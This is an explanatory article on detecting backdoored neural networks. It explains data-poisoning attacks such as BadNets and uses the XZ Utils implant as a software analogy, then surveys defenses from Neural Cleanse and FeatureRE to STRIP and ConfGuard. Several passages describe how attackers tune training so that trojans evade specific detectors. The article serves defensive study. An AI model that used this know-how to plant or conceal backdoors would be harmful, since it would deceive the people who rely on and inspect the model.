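# Behavioral testing versus weight inspection for detecting trojaned neural networks

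## What a trojaned network is, and the lesson from software

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples. A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in the network during or after training. A trojaned network works as its owner expects unless the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture or a certain phrase in a text.

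Trojans are a threat because many organizations use networks they did not train themselves. Training is expensive, so they hire a cloud provider to do it or download a trained network from a public repository, and they cannot check the history of the weights they receive. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US intelligence research agency, started a program on the problem called TrojAI. In the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe weight analysis and searching for the trigger as the two main strategies for finding trojans in a trained network.

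A defender can run the suspect network and judge it by its outputs (behavioral testing), or judge it from its parameters without running it on any input (weight inspection). In activation reading, which lies between the two, the defender runs the network and examines its internal values. People who defend ordinary software face a similar choice between watching a program run and reading its code. In their experience, they find implants more often by noticing odd behavior at run time than by reading the code. Since the late 2010s, researchers have been gathering evidence on whether this also holds for learned weights.

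### Planting a trojan by data poisoning

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, developed the method that most later experiments follow. In their scenario, a user specifies the architecture of a network (the number, size and type of its layers) and pays a trainer to find the weights. The user tests the returned network on labelled images withheld from the trainer and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. Because the user has fixed the architecture, a dishonest trainer cannot add a second network to recognize the trigger, so the same weights must both classify ordinary images and recognize the trigger.

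To find such weights, the attacker copies a random fraction of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies and changes their labels. The attacker then adds the copies to the original training set and trains the network mostly as usual. Training pushes the network towards the given label on every image, so the trained network classifies clean images correctly and stamped ones as the attacker wants.

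Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. In one version, they relabelled each stamped digit as the next digit up. The trojaned network's error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained without stamped images, and it gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of stamped images. The attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks in other settings with only 0.005%.

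A second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs and three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The three resulting networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a trojan. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

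Those averages include a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 76.3%, in the network with the bomb trigger. A buyer who compared the clean and trojaned networks class by class would have had reason to be suspicious, though poor training could explain the drop just as well. There was no such clue in the digit networks, and Gu and colleagues conclude that validation on clean images is not sufficient to detect the attack.

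The trojan also survived partial retraining. When the researchers adapted a trojaned network trained on US traffic signs to Swedish signs by retraining only its final layers, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images of signs with stickers. A network without the trojan, adapted the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

They also examined the networks' internals. In the digit networks, the first layer contained filters (small grids of weights that the network slides across the image) that clearly served to recognize the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. Some groups of neurons near the end of those networks became active only when the sticker was present, but finding them required images with the sticker, which a defender does not have. The earliest evidence on reading weights was therefore mixed, since the trojan was visible in the weights of the toy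 network but not in those of the more realistic one.

Poisoned data is the most common way to insert a trojan, but Reese and colleagues list two others. An attacker with access to the finished file can edit the weights directly, and an attacker who controls the design can build the trojan into the architecture.

### Measuring the attack and the detector

The target label is the class that a trojaned classifier outputs when the input contains the trigger. For the stickered stop signs, it was "speed limit". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behavior appears, so the bomb sticker had an ASR of 94.2%. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) computes the ASR by putting the trigger on every image in a test set and counting how often the network outputs the target label.

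Detectors usually give each network a score, and the user sets the threshold for calling a network trojaned. Researchers compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a detector scores a random trojaned network above a random clean one. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned networks scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean networks scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a trojaned network with a clean one. The trojaned networks at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all four clean ones, and the one at 0.4 outscores three, so the detector orders 11 of the 12 pairs correctly and its AUROC is about 0.92. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Some authors multiply the figure by 100.

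AUROC does not reflect how rare trojans are. Experimenters usually put trojans in about half of their test networks, but the share in a public repository is presumably far lower. If one network in 1,000 carried a trojan, a detector that caught 90% of trojans and wrongly flagged 5% of clean networks would raise about 55 false alarms for each trojan it caught.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The XZ Utils backdoor illustrates the lesson from software. XZ Utils is a package for compressing data, and its library, liblzma, is present on most Linux systems. On several popular versions of Linux, sshd, the program that accepts remote logins, loads liblzma indirectly. On 29 March 2024 the developer Andres Freund announced on a public security mailing list that someone had planted the backdoor in XZ Utils 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

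Freund found the backdoor by accident. Posting as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, a comment thread on the Linux news site LWN, he explained that he was running small benchmarks and wanted a quiet machine. He noticed sshd processes using a surprising amount of processor time even though the logins were failing immediately. A profiler traced the time to liblzma but could not match it to any named function. He then remembered an odd complaint from valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors. In his announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored library. The slow step was a search through the symbol tables in memory, which list function names and addresses, for the function the implant would replace. The delay was a by-product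 of installing the backdoor, which Freund never saw let anyone in.

Source code reviewers had missed the implant for several reasons, which Russ Cox reconstructed in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The attacker, under the name "Jia Tan", had spent more than two years as a helpful contributor and become a maintainer of the project. The malicious code was hidden in binary files that passed for test inputs. The project had long kept such files, many of them made by hand, and nobody reads them closely. The script that extracted the code during a build was missing from the public repository. *On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques* (2024) traces this to an entry in .gitignore, the list of files that the version-control system leaves out, so the script appeared only in the release archives. Release archives normally contain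 extra build files, so the script did not arouse suspicion there.

The run-time evidence was also nearly missed, and it took one person's persistence to trace a symptom to its source. Red Hat's Linux distributions began to show valgrind errors on 4 March, more than three weeks before the disclosure. Jia Tan published a sham fix on 8 March and quietly replaced the malicious files the next day. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and it ran only if certain environment variables had the expected values. Months earlier, Jia Tan had changed the project's automated fuzz tests to disable the mechanism that the backdoor would later use, although Cox allows that this change may have been innocent.

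People learned what the implant was for by reading its code after the alarm. Freund had established that it redirected a function that sshd calls to verify signatures, but he did not know what the injected code checked. In a preliminary account that Patrakov (2024) relayed on the same list, Filippo Valsorda reported that the replacement function took a hidden message from the key a visitor presents at login, verified that the attacker had signed it, and ran its contents as a command. If the signature was wrong or absent, the login continued as normal. Because of this, Valsorda wrote, nobody could build a reliable scanner to find infected servers over the network. Kaspersky's research site Securelist later described other functions, including hiding the attacker's connections from the server's logs and letting the attacker log in with any password.

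Comparing files was also informative, once someone had a reason to do it. *The xz attack shell script* (2024) compares the altered build script with the standard copy. The changes stand out, though Cox calls them "a fairly plausible set of diffs" that might have got past a reviewer. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers compiled version 5.6.0 and the older 5.4.7 and asked language models to summarize and judge the differences. GPT5 flagged the new version as malicious, but the smaller GPT5 mini, working from its own summaries, judged it benign. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) reports that a tool for monitoring software builds warned that the compile step was opening the two poisoned test files. Both experiments took place after the backdoor was public, so they show that these methods can find it, but not whether anyone would have used them in time.

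XZ Utils fits the lesson, since sshd's surprising use of processor time raised the alarm when weeks of public access to the source code had not. But "more often" is a claim about many implants, and one case cannot establish it. Known cases are also a skewed sample, because an implant that causes no delays or errors may never be discovered. In Valsorda's view, the XZ Utils backdoor "got caught by chance". The lesson is a generalization that needs testing even for software, and more so for networks.

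### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

Watching a deployed network for odd outputs resembles runtime monitoring, which is roughly what Freund was doing by accident. Trigger reconstruction uses optimization to search for an input pattern that makes the network misbehave as a trojaned one would. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, is the standard example. Trigger reconstruction resembles fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs and records the failures. Weight inspection, for instance by computing statistics of each layer's weights, resembles static code review.

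Subtracting the weights of a reference model, a trusted network of the same architecture, resembles the source diff that Cox ran on the build script. The subtraction may help, because when the TrojAI organizers put trojans into already trained networks, the weights moved only a little from their starting values. Reese and colleagues say this made detection easier in some ways, especially for methods that analyze weights.

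The comparison with software is weakest when it comes to reading, because people can follow source code but not weights. Even the small digit classifier in *BadNets* has about 280,000 weights, going by its layer sizes, and TrojAI models have up to 9 billion. A single weight means nothing by itself. Weight inspection therefore depends on statistics and on comparison with other networks, and a defender may correctly identify a trojaned network without learning what triggers it. By contrast, the people who read the XZ code could name the function it replaced and the check it performed.

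A poisoned image classifier lacks the kind of side effect that exposed the XZ backdoor, whose setup step slowed sshd. The classifier has no such step. It performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image of a given size, with or without the trigger, and it need not send any network traffic. Its only symptom is a wrong output on a triggered input. This difference also counts against applying the lesson from software to trojaned networks.

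In another respect, testers of networks are better off than testers of software. Many trojans have triggers that a search can at least approach, whereas no amount of fuzzing will produce the attacker's digital signature. Most of these searches use gradients, which measure how much each output would change if a given pixel changed slightly, and so show the defender which way to alter the image. Gradients are calculated from the weights, so a method that uses them requires the weights even if it counts as behavioral testing because it runs the network and judges it by its outputs. Gradients also work less well for language models, because text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) that can't be changed in tiny steps as an image can.

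Once engineers had decoded the XZ implant, nobody could take it for an honest mistake, but a patch that flips a network's answer may have nothing to do with an attacker. This is because clean networks also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to cause an error, and ordinary training can leave a trigger-like weakness called a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI and often turned out to be plain misclassification.

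### Three questions that sort the detectors

Dividing detectors into "behavioral" and "static" methods is too coarse, because a detector can run a network with or without access to its weights. It is more useful to classify detectors by whether they run the model, whether they need its weights, and whether they need outside material. This material is either a reference model or a labelled model population, which is a set of networks, each known to be clean or trojaned, used to train the detector.

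| Kind of detector | Software counterpart | Runs the model? | Needs the weights? | Needs a population or reference model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching outputs, sending fixed queries | Runtime monitoring | Yes | No | Sometimes a population |
| Trigger reconstruction | Fuzzing | Yes | Usually, for gradients | Usually neither |
| Activation reading | Tracing with a debugger | Yes | Yes | Varies |
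| Weight statistics | Static code review | No | Yes | Usually a population |
| Weight difference | Source diff | No | Yes | A reference model |

The answers determine who can use a method. A customer who reaches a model only through a provider's interface can do little more than send queries. Someone who has downloaded the weights can in principle use any row of the table, provided that the outside material exists. A labelled population takes a lot of compute to produce, because somebody has to train many networks that resemble the suspect, some clean and some trojaned. The organizers of TrojAI supplied 1,000 training networks for its first image round, in June 2020, and 12 for a round on large language models in April 2024. A reference model is much easier to obtain when the suspect descends from a public network, but the defender then has to trust that the public network is clean.

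## Reconstructing the trigger: Neural Cleanse and its successors

Trigger reconstruction in an image classifier looks for a small change to the images that makes the network give them all the same label. Any such change may be the trigger or something close to it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the search that most later methods build on. The search requires the network's weights, a set of correctly labelled clean images and a graphics processor.

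### Why a trojan makes one label easy to reach

To make a clean traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes label every picture "stop", someone would have to change each picture enough to outweigh the sign it shows. If the classifier is trojaned with "stop" as its target label, adding the trigger is enough, because training has taught it to label any picture with the trigger "stop". The smallest change that makes it label every picture "stop" is therefore no larger than the trigger. Attackers have a reason to keep the trigger small, since people notice large ones.

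Wang, Yao and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let δ(i) be the smallest change that makes the network give label i to any image, t the target label and |T| the size of the trigger. Then, for every other label i,

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i)

The first part follows from the definition of a trojan, as long as the trigger works on nearly all images. The second part is an assumption about clean labels. It fails if the network has a natural trojan, which the search cannot distinguish from a planted one.

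### Searching for the smallest patch

Neural Cleanse treats each label in turn as if it were the target and looks for the smallest patch that sends clean images to it. A patch has two parts. The mask, m, holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines where the patch goes. The pattern, Δ, holds the patch's colors. Applying the patch to an image x gives a new image x′:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

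A mask value of 1 replaces the original pixel with the pattern, 0 leaves it unchanged, and values in between blend the two. The attacks the researchers wanted to detect either replace a pixel or leave it alone, but the intermediate values let the search change the mask gradually and so use gradients.

The search looks for the mask and pattern that minimize the following sum over the clean images:

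ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the network and y is the label under test. The first term, the classification loss, is small when the network assigns a high probability to class y for the patched image. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values, or roughly the number of pixels the patch replaces. A solid square of 4 × 4 pixels has a norm of 16. λ sets how heavily the search penalizes size.

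At each step, the program puts the current patch on a batch of clean images and runs the network on them. It then uses gradients to adjust every mask value and color in the direction that lowers the sum. The network's weights do not change.

If λ is too large, the patch shrinks until it no longer works, and if it is too small, the patch covers more of the image than it needs to. The search program, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), starts λ at zero, so at first it optimizes only for the label. Once the patch has made the network assign that label to at least 99% of the images for ten steps in a row, the program gives λ a positive value. From then on, it raises λ after ten successive steps at 99% or better and lowers it after ten below 99%. It keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%.

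### Deciding whether a label stands out

A network with 43 labels yields 43 patches, one for each label. Even a clean network has a patch for every label, so finding one doesn't show that the network is trojaned. A patch much smaller than the rest suggests a trojan.

Neural Cleanse measures how unusual each label's norm is using the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the norms from their median. Unlike the standard deviation, the MAD changes little when a few values are extreme, which is useful because the defender is looking for extreme values. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its norm from the median, divided by this scaled MAD. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

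The published code includes a trojaned traffic-sign network as an example. Searching all 43 labels takes roughly ten minutes. The median norm is 64.47, the MAD that the program prints is 13.24, and the patch for label 33 has a norm of 16.12. Its anomaly index is

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

This is well above 2, so the program reports that the network is trojaned, with label 33 as the target. It flags no other label. In this network, the threshold of 2 flags any norm below about 38, since 64.47 − 2 × 13.24 = 37.99.

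The printed MAD of 13.24 must already include the factor 1.4826, because the paper's definition of the index requires that factor and the program divides by 13.24 without further adjustment. The unscaled MAD would be about 8.93. Applying the factor to 13.24 again would give an index of only 2.46, and dividing by the unscaled MAD would give 5.41.

Wang, Yao and colleagues justify the threshold by saying that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This assumes a normal distribution and considers one label at a time. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. At that rate, a clean traffic-sign network would have about one suspicious label, and a clean network that recognizes 1,283 faces would have about 29. The clean networks in their tests had none, presumably because norms cannot fall below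 zero and do not follow a normal distribution. These tests, rather than statistical theory, therefore support the threshold.

### What the first tests found

The researchers tested six trojaned networks. They planted four of the trojans themselves by data poisoning, using a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. These four networks recognize handwritten digits, German traffic signs and two sets of faces. Each trojan had an attack success rate of at least 97%, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.62 percentage points.

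The other two networks came from the inventors of a different method, called Trojan Attack. The attacker picks neurons inside a trained network, designs a trigger that strongly activates them, and retrains the network to connect them to the target label. One network's trigger was a square and the other's resembled a watermark, and each covered 7% of the image.

| Network | Labels | Norm of the true trigger | Norm of the reconstructed trigger |
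|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

All six trojaned networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. Neural Cleanse also identified the target label every time, but it wrongly flagged 23 other labels in the YouTube Face network and one in Trojan Square. The researchers do not consider this a problem, because those labels are easier to reach than others and repairing them does little harm. That is reasonable for an owner who wants to repair the network, but an investigator trying to learn which label the attacker targeted would have 24 candidates in the YouTube Face network.

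In the four networks with a white-square trigger, the reconstructed trigger was in the same place as the true one and looked roughly similar, though some pixels were missing or had the wrong color. The researchers suggest that a network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and color, and that the size penalty removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the trojan. In the two Trojan Attack networks, the reconstructed triggers were in a different place, looked different, and were about 11 and 6 times smaller than the true ones. A defender can learn the trojan's target label from such a reconstruction, but not what the true trigger looks like.

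To check that both patches set off the same trojan, the researchers looked at the neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, the average activation of these neurons was 43 on clean images, 270 with the reconstructed trigger and 304 with the true one.

Neural Cleanse also tried to use the reconstructed trigger to remove the trojan, a more practical test of how well it matches the true trigger. After the traffic-sign network was briefly retrained on correctly labeled images containing the reconstructed trigger, the true trigger's attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.14%. In all six networks, it fell to 6.7% or less. Switching off neurons worked less well when the two triggers differed. With 30% of the neurons off in Trojan Square, the reconstructed trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the true one still succeeded 87.3% of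 the time.

Six networks are a small sample, and the detector's developers chose the attacks, planted most of the trojans and set the threshold themselves. They warn users of the code that wrong settings have led to poor detection. A fairer test needs networks trojaned by someone else, which the Trojan Detection Challenge provided in 2022.

The method was also slow, because the number of searches grows with the number of labels. For YouTube Face, one search took 14.6 seconds on average and the full set took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. For the largest networks, the full set could take up to 17 days. The researchers noticed that the target label usually ranked near the top after about a dozen steps, so they stopped all the searches early and finished only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours, and the target label still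 stood out.

### Breaking the assumptions

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, that the attacker targets few labels, that one fixed pattern works on images of every class, and that the defender has clean images. Wang, Yao and colleagues, who developed the method, tested several of these assumptions.

Besides plain squares, the search detected squares of randomly colored pixels in all four tasks, and triangles and checkerboards on traffic signs. The trigger's size affects detection more than its pattern does. As the researchers enlarged the white square on the traffic signs, the reconstructed trigger grew too, and once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, or about 19% of the image, the reconstructed trigger's norm was no longer unusual. The limit depends on how hard the clean labels are to reach. It was 18% of the image for the digits, which have only ten classes, and 39% for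 YouTube Face. The researchers note that people can spot large triggers more easily, but that an attacker might still find an inconspicuous one.

An attacker can also plant a separate trigger for each of several labels. Each target label has a small norm, so small norms become less unusual as the number of targets grows. On traffic signs, the anomaly index became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels were targets. The limit was 3 of 10 labels for the digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. Only the comparison between labels failed. The search still reconstructed the right trigger for every target label, and someone who looked at the patches could have recognized them. Several triggers for the same label are a milder problem. With nine white squares in different positions, one run found only one of them, but three rounds of detection and repair brought the ASR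 of all nine below 5%.

Some trojans work only on images of certain classes. A trigger might make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs without affecting other signs. Because no small patch then sends every image to the target label, the basic search finds nothing unusual. The search can instead be run separately for each pair of source class and target label. This worked for one trojan on the digits, which have 90 such pairs. But it multiplies the running time by roughly the number of labels, so the 5.2 hours for YouTube Face would become about nine months on the same graphics card. Neural Cleanse proposes a divide-and-conquer scheme that would need much less computation, but does not evaluate it.

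One of the earliest trojans, a version of *BadNets* that relabelled each digit stamped with the trigger as the next one up, violates two assumptions. Every label is a target, and each is a target for images of only one class.

*CLEAR* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack with no trigger. The attacker trains the network to misclassify one or a few specific images and leaves everything else unchanged. There is no pattern to stamp on other images, so Neural Cleanse gives much the same result as for a clean network. Such an attack falls outside the usual definition of a trojan, but a buyer would still want to know about it.

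Clean images are the easiest of the four requirements to meet. Neural Cleanse works about as well with test images as with the original training set, and later methods need far fewer images. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, report reliably recovering a trigger from a single image. They first convert the suspect network into a smoothed classifier, which combines the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the image.

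How the attacker trains the network can also affect whether scanners detect the trojan. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2024) reports that existing scanners had difficulty with trojaned classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to make a network resist them. It also notes that few scanners work well without assumptions about the attack.

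### Faster and more selective searches

Researchers soon proposed fixes for particular weaknesses. ABS ("artificial brain stimulation"), from 2019, starts with neurons rather than labels. It sets one neuron at a time to various levels of activity and checks whether the score of a single label rises sharply regardless of the input. It then tries to reconstruct a trigger that excites the suspicious neurons. ABS therefore depends less on the trigger's size and on a large set of clean images, but it works only if a small number of neurons can set off the trojan. It is also partly activation reading, since the defender has to intervene inside the network.

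TABOR (2020) keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but adds more penalties. A search that penalizes only size can return pixels scattered across the image, or a patch that changes the label by covering the main object rather than by activating a trojan. The added penalties discourage both results and are meant to reduce false alarms.

K-Arm, from 2021, reduces the computation the search requires. It is named after a standard problem in statistics, in which a gambler must divide a limited budget among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") without knowing which pays best. K-Arm treats each label as a machine. It runs the search briefly for every label, then spends most of the remaining steps on the labels that look most promising, with some random choices so that it does not drop a label too early just because its search started slowly. The early stopping in Neural Cleanse is a cruder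 version of this idea.

In Neural Cleanse, the best colors for the pattern depend on where the mask is, and vice versa. PixelBackdoor, from 2022, removes the mask and optimizes the change to each pixel directly, with a penalty on the number of pixels that change. In the reported experiments, it found smaller triggers with higher success rates than mask-based searches did.

All four repairs make the search for a patch faster or more accurate. They help less if the trigger is not a patch.

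### Triggers that have no fixed pattern

Around 2020, researchers began to publish attacks whose triggers alter the whole image. One attack uses a photo filter that changes the picture's style. WaNet, from 2021, warps the image slightly. The input-aware attack, from 2020, uses a generator to produce a different pattern for each image. Neural Cleanse's formula cannot represent these triggers because it applies the same mask and pattern to every image.

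In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) moved part of the search for the trigger inside the network. They reasoned that a trigger that works on any picture must produce some internal values that stay nearly the same across pictures. They examined the last convolutional layer of networks with six kinds of trojan and found this pattern in most triggered inputs, even when the triggers varied from image to image.

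Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network at that layer. The first part turns an image into a list of internal values, or features, a, and the second part turns the features into a label. FeatureRE then looks for a mask m and a pattern t among the features, much as Neural Cleanse does among the pixels, and feeds the second part the combination

(1 − m) · a + m · t

Unlike pixels, features have no natural limits, so a search over them alone could return values that no real image would produce. To prevent this, FeatureRE trains a small second network alongside the search. This network alters images as a trigger would, and FeatureRE takes t from the average features of the altered images. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the features under the mask must vary little from one altered image to the next, and the mask may cover only a small part of the features (5% by default).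 If the combination produces the label under test for more than 80% of images, FeatureRE reports a trojan.

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs. For each kind of attack, they used 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks and gave the defender ten clean images per class. The table shows how many of the 20 trojaned networks each method detected.

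| Trigger | ABS | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 11 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Different pattern for each image | 3 | 3 | 2 | 19 |

In each comparison, TABOR also flagged three of the 20 clean networks, FeatureRE flagged one, and ABS and K-Arm flagged none. K-Arm made no mistakes on fixed patches but missed every photo filter. For the last two triggers, TABOR flagged as many clean networks as trojaned ones, which is no better than guessing. A clean report from such a method therefore rules out only trojans of the kind the method can represent.

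FeatureRE tests each label against a fixed threshold instead of comparing it with the others, and it searches every pair of source class and target label. Both choices help when every label is a target. In a smaller test with the attack that relabels each class as the next, it detected nine of ten trojaned networks and flagged one of ten clean ones. It still needs clean images, and its accuracy fell considerably with fewer than ten per class.

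These figures have the same weakness as those for Neural Cleanse, since the developers trained the networks and chose the attacks, including several that violate the assumptions of competing methods. One of the developers, Shiqing Ma, had also helped develop ABS and K-Arm, so careless handling of those two methods is less likely to explain the gap.

FeatureRE's developers tested it against an adaptive attacker, which few of the experiments so far had done. This attacker knows how FeatureRE works and adds a term to the training loss that ties the trojan's features to ordinary ones. FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% on ordinary BadNets trojans to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The change also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4% and the ASR from 99.98% to 93.7%. Wang, Mei and colleagues take these losses as confirmation that a trojan needs separate features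 to work well. However, a buyer would notice the lower accuracy only if they knew how accurate the network should have been, and an ASR of 93.7% is still high enough for most attackers.

### Searching for words

Even a simple trigger is hard to search for in text, because text consists of discrete tokens. A network converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a search can use gradients to adjust those numbers. But most lists of numbers do not correspond to any token, so the search may end at a "trigger" that nobody could type.

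PICCOLO, one of two 2022 methods that search over mixtures of words, rewrites the suspect text classifier in an equivalent form that accepts a probability for each word in the vocabulary instead of a single word. It then adjusts the probabilities gradually and picks out the words with the highest ones. These words are only candidates, because the best mixture may not give the true trigger full probability. PICCOLO therefore also checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the likely words, which can expose a trojan even if the search has not recovered the exact phrase.

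Dynamic bound-scaling uses a number called the temperature to push the mixture toward real tokens. At a high temperature, many tokens contribute and the search can move freely between them. The program gradually lowers the temperature so that one token comes to dominate at each position. If the search settles on tokens that do not produce the target label, the program raises the temperature again and continues from there. A failed search is easy to recognize in this setting because an incorrect phrase usually has little effect on the label.

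In their developers' tests, both methods detected trojans better than earlier searches did, again on collections of networks known to be clean or trojaned. The tests used classifiers, such as networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. When a classifier has only two or three labels, a defender can try each one as the target. A model that writes free text has no such list, so the defender has to guess the hidden behavior before searching for the words that trigger it.

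## Watching outputs and sending fixed test queries

A defender can also test a network's behavior without searching for a trigger. The defender can run an output monitor alongside the deployed network to check each input for signs of a trigger, or send the network a fixed set of test queries before deployment and judge it by its answers.

A monitor can catch a trojan only when someone sends the trigger, so it has to run for as long as the network is in use. Test queries can be run before an attack, but the tester doesn't know the trigger, so they work only if the trojan also changes how the network responds to inputs without it. The XZ software backdoor had a similar side effect, slowing down logins that had nothing to do with the attacker.

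### Blending images at run time

Attackers usually want a trigger that works on any image. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, use this to detect trojans, since such a trigger should still work after the defender has distorted the rest of the image. In their example, a small square in the corner makes a trojaned digit classifier predict 7. The network's predictions varied when they blended a clean 8 with pictures of other digits, but it predicted 7 every time when they added the square to the same 8 and repeated the blending.

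STRIP makes N copies of each incoming image, blends each copy with a different clean image and runs the network on all of them. For the nth blend, it computes the entropy

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability the network assigns to class i. The entropy is 0 if the network is certain of one class. With ten classes it can reach log₂ 10, or about 3.32, if the network considers them all equally likely. STRIP averages the entropies of the blends,

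H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ

and rejects the incoming image if H is at or below a threshold.

Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures the network's uncertainty about each blend separately. If the network gave every blend of a clean image a different label with complete confidence, H would be 0 and STRIP would reject the image. The method therefore relies on blending to lower the network's confidence as well as change its predictions.

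The defender has no triggered images, so they must use clean ones to set the threshold. STRIP assumes that the entropies of clean images follow a normal distribution and lets the user choose what share of clean images to reject. In one network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Rejecting 1% of them puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about 0.27.

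The researchers tested five combinations of task and trigger, using 100 blends per image and 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each test. With the threshold set to reject 1% of clean images, the method caught every triggered image in four of the five tests. In the other, which used the square trigger on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%. The paper's claim that this setting always keeps the miss rate below 1% is therefore true only of the average. Keeping the rate below 1% in that test required rejecting 3% of clean digits.

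STRIP does not depend on the trigger's size. It made no errors when the trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty spread over the whole image, which is far larger than the triggers Neural Cleanse can handle. It also needs only the network's output probabilities, so a customer without the weights can use it. However, it adds computation to every input. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, but they added 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6.

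The blending test fails on triggers that work only on images from certain classes. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger that made a network label images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes "horse". It worked on 98.2% of those images but on fewer than 20% of ships and trucks. Such a trigger depends on features of the image's original class, which blending can weaken, so the network's answers vary much as they do for a clean image. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but a defender who had never seen a triggered image would not know where to set the entropy threshold.

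An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train the network so that triggered images no longer have unusually low entropy. Gao and colleagues tried this by adding randomly labeled blends of triggered images to the training set. The attack success rate stayed at 99.95%, and the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar. However, the entropy of clean images rose above 3.0, compared with an average of 1.11 in the earlier network with the same trigger, and the researchers argue that a defender would notice this. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that avoids this problem by adding two terms to the training loss that penalize any shift from the original entropies. Clean and triggered images then have nearly identical entropies under STRIP, and the entropies of clean images look normal. The change lowers accuracy on clean images from 99.1% to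 97.4% and the attack success rate from almost 100% to 95.2%.

STRIP checks for predictions that stay the same when they should change. Freund noticed the slow logins by accident, but nobody would find this symptom that way, because it appears only when the defender alters a triggered image.

### Monitoring a language model's confidence

STRIP was designed for classifiers, and running a large language model many times for each request would be slow and expensive. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that needs only the run that produces the answer.

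A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In ordinary text, several continuations are often plausible, and the highest probability drops at those points. When a trojan makes the model output a fixed sentence, there are fewer such points because the attacker has trained the model on that sentence many times. If 10% of 10,000 training examples end in the attacker's sentence and training goes through the set three times, the model is trained on that sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example three times. It memorizes the sentence and reproduces it with almost complete certainty at every token, a pattern the researchers call "sequence lock".

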